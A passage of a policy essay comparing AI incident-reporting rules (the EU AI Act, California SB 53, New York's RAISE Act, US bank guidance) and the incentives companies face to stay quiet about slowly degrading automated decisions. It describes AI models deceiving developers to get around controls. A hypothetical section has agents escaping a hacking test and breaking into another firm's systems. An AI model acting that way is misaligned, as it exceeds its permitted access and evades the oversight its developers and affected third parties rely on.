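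The bank can't report its decline as serious harm to property either, because under the draft, financial firms that already report under DORA, the EU's rules on financial firms' technology, report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. DORA would miss the bank's decline for the same reasons it would miss the insurer's, so neither law would cover it. The insurer in the running example has even less to report, since deciding claims for damaged cars isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

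According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of the provider or the deployer (the organisation using the system) becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later finding of the cause. The draft guidance lists software updates and configuration changes as possible alterations, so a company may have to notify officials before it rolls back a bad release. Software operators usually roll back first and look for the cause afterwards.

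Companies may also disagree about what to report. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, says the industry has widely criticised the terms in the definition of a serious incident as vague or undefined. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already noted that it is hard to get everyone to apply the threshold consistently.

The reporting rule in Article 73 came into force on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. But an amending law (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) postponed the provisions that define high-risk systems. Those provisions now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts. Until they apply, it is hard to see which systems a provider would have to report on.

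The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when those provisions begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore install its system in 2026, leave its design unchanged, and remain exempt even as the system got worse because the applicants had changed.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

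California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, when either results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

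Before passing the bill, California legislators limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to the State Assembly's analysis.

A two-point fall in accuracy is far from fitting any of these categories. The bank isn't a frontier developer, and even if its system runs on a frontier model, the model's developer doesn't have to report the fall. SB 53 was in force when three changes made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026, and none of them came close to meeting its definition of a reportable incident.

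New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it was not specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main remaining difference in reporting is the deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Members of the public can also report incidents. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk reference works, says a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Someone reporting the bank's slow decline would have trouble giving a date.

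| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Is a two-point fall over a year reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | providers of high-risk AI systems | national authorities, or the Commission's AI Office for some systems | 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements) | only if it leads to a listed harm |
| California SB 53 | developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | no |
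| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | developers of frontier models | a new state office | 72 hours | no |

Each reporting period starts when someone learns of the incident. In Europe, it starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, and in California when the developer discovers it. Under the governor's memorandum on the New York law, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. This works for obvious events. But a bank that never rechecks its loan decisions won't become aware that they are getting worse, so it would have nothing to report even under a much broader definition of an incident.

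### Rules that require measurement

A duty to measure performance would deal with that problem, and some regulators have moved toward one. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their use. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* says this is meant to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Another article requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in its instructions, which gives customers a baseline. A provider that followed both rules carefully would find the two-point fall and then have to determine whether the system still complied with the Act.

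The monitoring plan is part of the provider's technical documentation, which authorities can request but customers generally can't. The original Act required the Commission to adopt binding rules by February 2026 on what a plan must include. Under the amended version, the Commission only has to publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. Until then, providers have little guidance on how many decisions to recheck or how large a decline matters.

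American bank regulators have asked for this kind of monitoring since 2011 and revised their advice on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, and checking whether it still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. It notes that these checks can reveal "performance deterioration over time", and suggests that banks adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model that has drifted too far. It also advises banks to monitor models they buy, even if the supplier won't share the code.

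Applying this guidance to the bank's lending system would probably alert its managers to the decline, although the bank would still learn nothing about applicants it wrongly refused. But the guidance isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, complains that for now bankers have to work out agentic AI for themselves.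 The guidance covers the bank's system if it is a conventional statistical model, but not if the bank replaces it with a large language model.

The definitions also miss simpler procedures. The bank guidance excludes plain arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, and Horizon added up sales, so probably neither definition would have covered them.

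On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that many such devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave once patients and clinical practice change. It asks what should trigger a closer look at a device and how people "define and respond to performance degradation". Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stressed that the request was neither guidance nor a proposal, so it creates no new duty for a hospital or manufacturer that notices a decline.

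The existing rule that best suits slow degradation is in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. Its definition of an incident, which the Commission's draft quotes in a footnote, includes "deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device". Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that aren't serious in themselves, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of the device's benefits and risks. They measure it against a rate stated beforehand in the device's documentation, so a trend can require a report even when no single incident would. But the rule covers only medical devices, and it counts only the incidents that somebody notices. A similar rule for loans would reliably detect the bank's two-point fall only if reviewers rechecked about 2,200 decisions at the start of the year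 and another 2,200 at the end.

### A sudden failure by AI agents

Sudden failures by AI systems can become public quickly even where reporting laws are weak. For example, a developer's AI agents might escape a test of their hacking ability and break into another company's computers. That company could find the intrusion in its own records and announce it, perhaps before the developer realised that its agents were responsible.

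Investigators would have a definite period to examine and records of what each agent did and wrote, if the developer had kept them. An agent's writing isn't always a reliable guide to why it acted, and the developer would have an interest in how the public understood its agents' motives. Those are good reasons to bring in outside investigators, though they would still depend on what the developer had recorded and was willing to hand over.

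Even this incident might not meet California's definition. If it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, it could qualify only as deception that gets around a developer's controls. The agents would have escaped the test, but lawyers could dispute whether they had deceived the developer and whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Article 73 wouldn't apply, because the agents would have been in an internal test, not in a high-risk product on the European market. The AI Act separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and separate guidance covers those reports.

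The public would learn about such a breach because the victim had its own systems and records and a reason to speak. The bank's refused applicants have no such systems or records. They may have a reason to complain, but most of them don't know it.

### Databases built from the news

Where the law doesn't require a report, the public record consists largely of what journalists write. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, lets anyone submit a news article or other published account of harm involving AI. Editors review the submissions and group reports about the same event under one numbered incident. By the end of 2025 the database held more than 1,000 incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to scan news articles from around the world, pick out those that seem to describe harm from AI, and group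 them into events. The monitor lists thousands of these events.

The two totals shouldn't be compared, because editors choose the entries for one and a program selects them for the other. The OECD also distinguishes incidents, which harmed someone, from hazards, which could have. Both totals will rise when journalists become more interested in AI, even if the systems are no worse, just as a count of cloud outages taken from headlines depends on which outages made the news.

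Press reports are a reasonable source for a chatbot that insults customers or a faked video that defrauds a company. They are a poor source for gradual decline, because journalists need an event to write about. Robodebt has an entry in the AI Incident Database, but by the time newspapers covered it, thousands of people had received bills and begun to compare them. A system that wrongly refuses a few more people each month gets no coverage until a court, an auditor or an academic finds the pattern. A researcher who used either database to estimate how often AI systems get worse would find very few cases, and those would mostly reflect what newspapers choose to print.

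### Why a company would keep quiet

A company that is down can't keep the fact from its customers, so it may as well explain. The choice is different when customers haven't noticed. Suppose that admitting a decline would cost the insurer £2 million in reopened claims and lost business, and that being exposed after saying nothing would cost £10 million. Silence is then cheaper on average whenever

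chance of exposure < 2 / 10 = 20%

An unreported outage has a close to 100% chance of being discovered. For the decline in the claims program, the chance might be 5%, so staying silent would cost the insurer £0.5 million on average, compared with £2 million for reporting it. The insurer also saves money on wrongly refused claims for as long as the decline continues, which reduces the cost of silence further.

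OpenAI and Anthropic did publish detailed postmortems about worsening answers, but only after users had complained publicly, so the problems were mostly exposed already. Companies can also gain trust by being candid, particularly with engineers who read postmortems, and some managers would publish because they think it right. Both reasons are probably weaker for an insurer whose customers don't read postmortems.

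An audit creates a legal risk for the company because it leaves a record that a court could later demand. Rod Ismay used a similar argument against an independent review of Horizon. If a law requires a company to report only what it knows, the easiest way to comply is not to check. Legislators could avoid this by requiring companies to audit a sample every year and publish the result. Publishing would also be less of a disadvantage if every insurer had to do it, since an honest company would no longer look like the worst for being the only one to publish.

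### Auditors, customers' logs and confidential reports

Outside audits raise the chance of exposure directly. Suppose a regulator picks a tenth of insurers at random each year and rechecks enough claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point decline. The chance of catching a particular insurer is then 8% in one year, and over three years it is

1 − 0.92³ = 22%

which is enough to make silence the more expensive choice in the example. At 2,200 claims in each of two periods and 20 minutes a claim, an audit would take nearly 1,500 hours per insurer. Auditors whom the insurer chooses and pays would cost the public nothing, but they would have a reason not to find much.

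Customers with good records can do some of this themselves, as the analysis of Claude Code logs showed. A hospital or bank that buys a model can keep every input and output and rerun a fixed set of cases each month. People with a single claim have to pool their experience. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, publishes the share of complaints it upholds against individual companies. If that share rose for one insurer and not for the others, that would suggest the insurer's decisions were getting worse. The figure covers only people who complain, though, and an insurer can keep it low by settling its weakest cases before they reach the ombudsman.

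Aviation suggests another model. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no routine way to warn TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

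The arrangement works partly because the organisation that receives the reports is separate from the one that punishes. An equivalent for automated decisions could let a claims assessor describe how a redesigned form had confused the insurer's program, and other insurers could check their own forms without learning which company was involved. This would address the fear of blame that Allspaw described and, unlike most internal postmortems, reach other companies.

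Confidential reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent, and customers can't use anonymous reports to choose an insurer. Reporting also depends on someone noticing the problem. A pilot knows when the plane has just missed a mountain, but nothing comparable alerts the operator of a program that is 0.2 percentage points worse than last month. The people most likely to notice a decline are those who see its results pile up, such as appeals clerks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53's whistleblower protection as covering dangers from a catastrophic risk and violations of the law on large models. New York's public channel takes reports of critical safety incidents. A clerk who has seen customers win more of their appeals every quarter couldn't use either the protection or the channel.
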